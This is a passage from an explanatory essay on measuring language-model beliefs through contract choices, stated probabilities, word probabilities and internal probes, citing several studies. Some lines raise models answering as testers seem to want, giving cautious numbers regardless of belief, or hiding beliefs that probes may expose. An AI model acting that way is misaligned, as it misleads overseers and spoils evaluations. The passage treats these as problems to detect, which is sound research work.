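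A model may also be playing a character, for example if the instructions call it a gloomy harbour master. Leaving out the instructions doesn't guarantee a neutral answer, because companies train their models to behave as a certain kind of assistant. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief belongs to the model, to one conversation or to a character, and suggest measuring how closely these candidates agree. The observer could run the procedure with and without the harbour master instructions. If both runs give 0.54, the role makes no difference to this belief.

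Some models refuse to say what they prefer because they were trained to deny having preferences. The observer should count refusals separately from ties. If a model refuses mainly when a question mentions danger, dropping those questions will leave a misleading sample. Instead of asking what the model prefers, the observer can say that a client wants the hospital to have the money and ask which contract the client should hope for. The model then doesn't have to claim any desire of its own, though it does have to adopt the client's.

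Contracts also look like textbook puzzles, and a model that recognizes a famous gambling problem may give the famous answer. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, a model had solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise instead of noticing a changed detail. At least some of the contracts should therefore look like ordinary business. A model that suspects a test may give the answer it thinks the testers want, so it helps to place some of the choices within ordinary work.

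### Asking for a number

There are quicker ways of measuring what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether something inside a model deserves to count as a belief:

- accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know
- coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of probability and stays the same when someone rewords the sentence
- uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects
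- use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write

These standards also work for comparing measures that don't look inside the model. Choices between contracts meet the standard of use fairly well, since choosing is something the model does, though it may act differently outside the experiment. The urn and ferry contracts test accuracy and coherence. On uniformity, Smolin and Wilder found that for the strongest models, a rule fitted to decisions in two of the three areas predicted decisions in the third very well.

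Asking the model for a probability takes only one question. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder found that this one answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. But they used the stated probabilities to set the scale of their estimates, so the result shows that a stated 70 per cent usually goes with more confident decisions than a stated 60, not that either number is right. To check the numbers, they told models to act only above a certain probability and looked at where the models switched. The strongest models switched close to the probability they were given. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet.

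*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a different test of whether a model uses the probabilities it states. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease and, in separate conversations, recommends testing half of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, the model's recommendations reflected information that its stated probabilities left out.

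Other details of the question matter too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares how confident models are in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own and when it presents it as the user's. A model's degree of belief in the answer should be the same in both cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has models choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Choosing a phrase may be easier for a model than giving a number, but "Likely" covers 0.6 to 0.7, which would be too coarse for the ferry example.

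### Reading the probabilities of words

An observer with enough access to a model can look at the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word after "Will the ferry leave late?", instead of relying on its statements. Keeling and Street explain why this is less direct than it looks. The model could also answer "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all these answers. It might also say "probably", and it isn't clear how to combine a 70 per cent chance of "Yes" with a 12 per cent chance of "probably". Rewording the question can change all these probabilities.

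The probability a language model gives a word may not measure its belief. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes three things that a model's word probabilities could represent. Consider a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model that imitates ordinary writing may give "heads" a probability above 0.6, because people mention heads more often than tails. A model that reports the chances should give "heads" 0.6. A model that tries to guess the next toss correctly should give "heads" a probability of 1, because heads is always the best guess, although the model might believe that the chance of heads is 0.6.

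Counting how often a model gives an answer has the same weakness, because the counts come from these probabilities. By the four standards, word probabilities can be accurate about which answer is right but are often incoherent. They affect what the model writes, but this doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, which requires a belief that helps determine those probabilities.

In an experiment with older models, different measures of confidence gave different results. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o various kinds of evidence about questions and measured their confidence from word probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence. Good evidence raised confidence on all three measures. Evidence that mentioned the right answer but supported it badly, for example with a guess or a vague memory, slightly raised confidence on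 the first two measures but made no significant difference to stated confidence. Irrelevant evidence, which should have changed nothing, lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence on one set of science questions from 0.925 to 0.861.

### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some feature from a language model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. To measure beliefs, they show the model true and false sentences and train the probe to tell from the numbers which kind the model has just read. Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking inside the model because researchers can inspect and alter its internal state far more precisely than a person's brain. In 2024 they also thought that models offered too little behaviour to study, but models that work for long periods with software tools now give an observer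 much more.

Accuracy alone turned out to be a poor guide for training probes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

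Probes trained only for coherence did no better. Collin Burns and colleagues had trained probes without labelling sentences as true or false, and required only that the values for a sentence and its negation add up to about 1 and lie far apart. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied this method to simple sentences in the model LLaMA 30B, the probes met the requirement but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. One probe gave an average of 0.968 to sentences without "not" and 0.035 to sentences with it. These values add up almost exactly to 1, but the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Probes could also meet the requirement by tracking many other properties, such as being true and widely believed. The same problem arose with the farmer who ranked sentences by rainfall, whose answers passed every formal test.

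This kind of probe also cannot measure a degree of belief. Its training rewards outputs near 0 and 1, so it would score better with 0.99 and 0.01 for the ferry than with 0.54 and 0.46. Training a probe on sentences about urns with known proportions of coloured balls would avoid this problem, since the correct output for "the ball is purple" would sometimes be 0.4.

The evidence on uniformity and use was mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found signs that models store the truth of positive and negative sentences about cities differently. But Marks and Tegmark also altered what seemed to be a model's internal marker for truth and checked whether this changed which statements the model called true. If altering the marker systematically makes the model's answers worse, the model probably uses it to some extent. All these probe studies date from 2024 or earlier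 and used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so newer models may store this information more uniformly, or less.

### What to do when the measures disagree

Suppose the model's choices imply a probability of 0.54 that the ferry will be late, the model states 0.70, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether the ferry will be late. The 0.95 needn't conflict with the other two, because if the model is trying to give the likelier answer, "Yes" is correct whether it thinks a late ferry is 54 or 70 per cent likely.

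To investigate the gap between 0.54 and the stated 0.70, the observer can measure 50 other sentences both ways and compare the two rankings. If they nearly match, the model probably has one set of opinions and states them on a stretched scale. Smolin and Wilder suggest something similar about weaker models, whose answers seem to reflect a common degree of belief, though not as an exact probability. In that case, the observer can use the other sentences to estimate what a stated 0.70 usually corresponds to. If the rankings differ a lot, no single number will predict both what the model says and what it chooses, and the observer should report the two separately.

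The observer can also compare how the measures respond to new information. Adding a gale warning to the forecast should raise all of them. If the probability inferred from the model's choices rises from 0.54 to 0.85 but its stated probability stays at 0.70, the model may have learned to give a cautious number whatever it believes.

If a probe indicates that the model expects the ferry to leave on time, but the model's words and choices both favour a late departure, the model may be hiding what it believes. The probe may also be reading something else, such as what most passengers would expect. To find out, the observer can change the part of the internal state that the probe reads, so that a late departure looks more likely, and ask about the contracts again. If the probe has found a belief that guides the model's choices, the number of red balls at which the model switches should rise for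 the contract that pays if the ferry leaves late and fall for the contract that pays if it doesn't. If the first number rises but the second doesn't fall, the change has made ferry contracts more attractive to the model without changing what it believes about the ferry.
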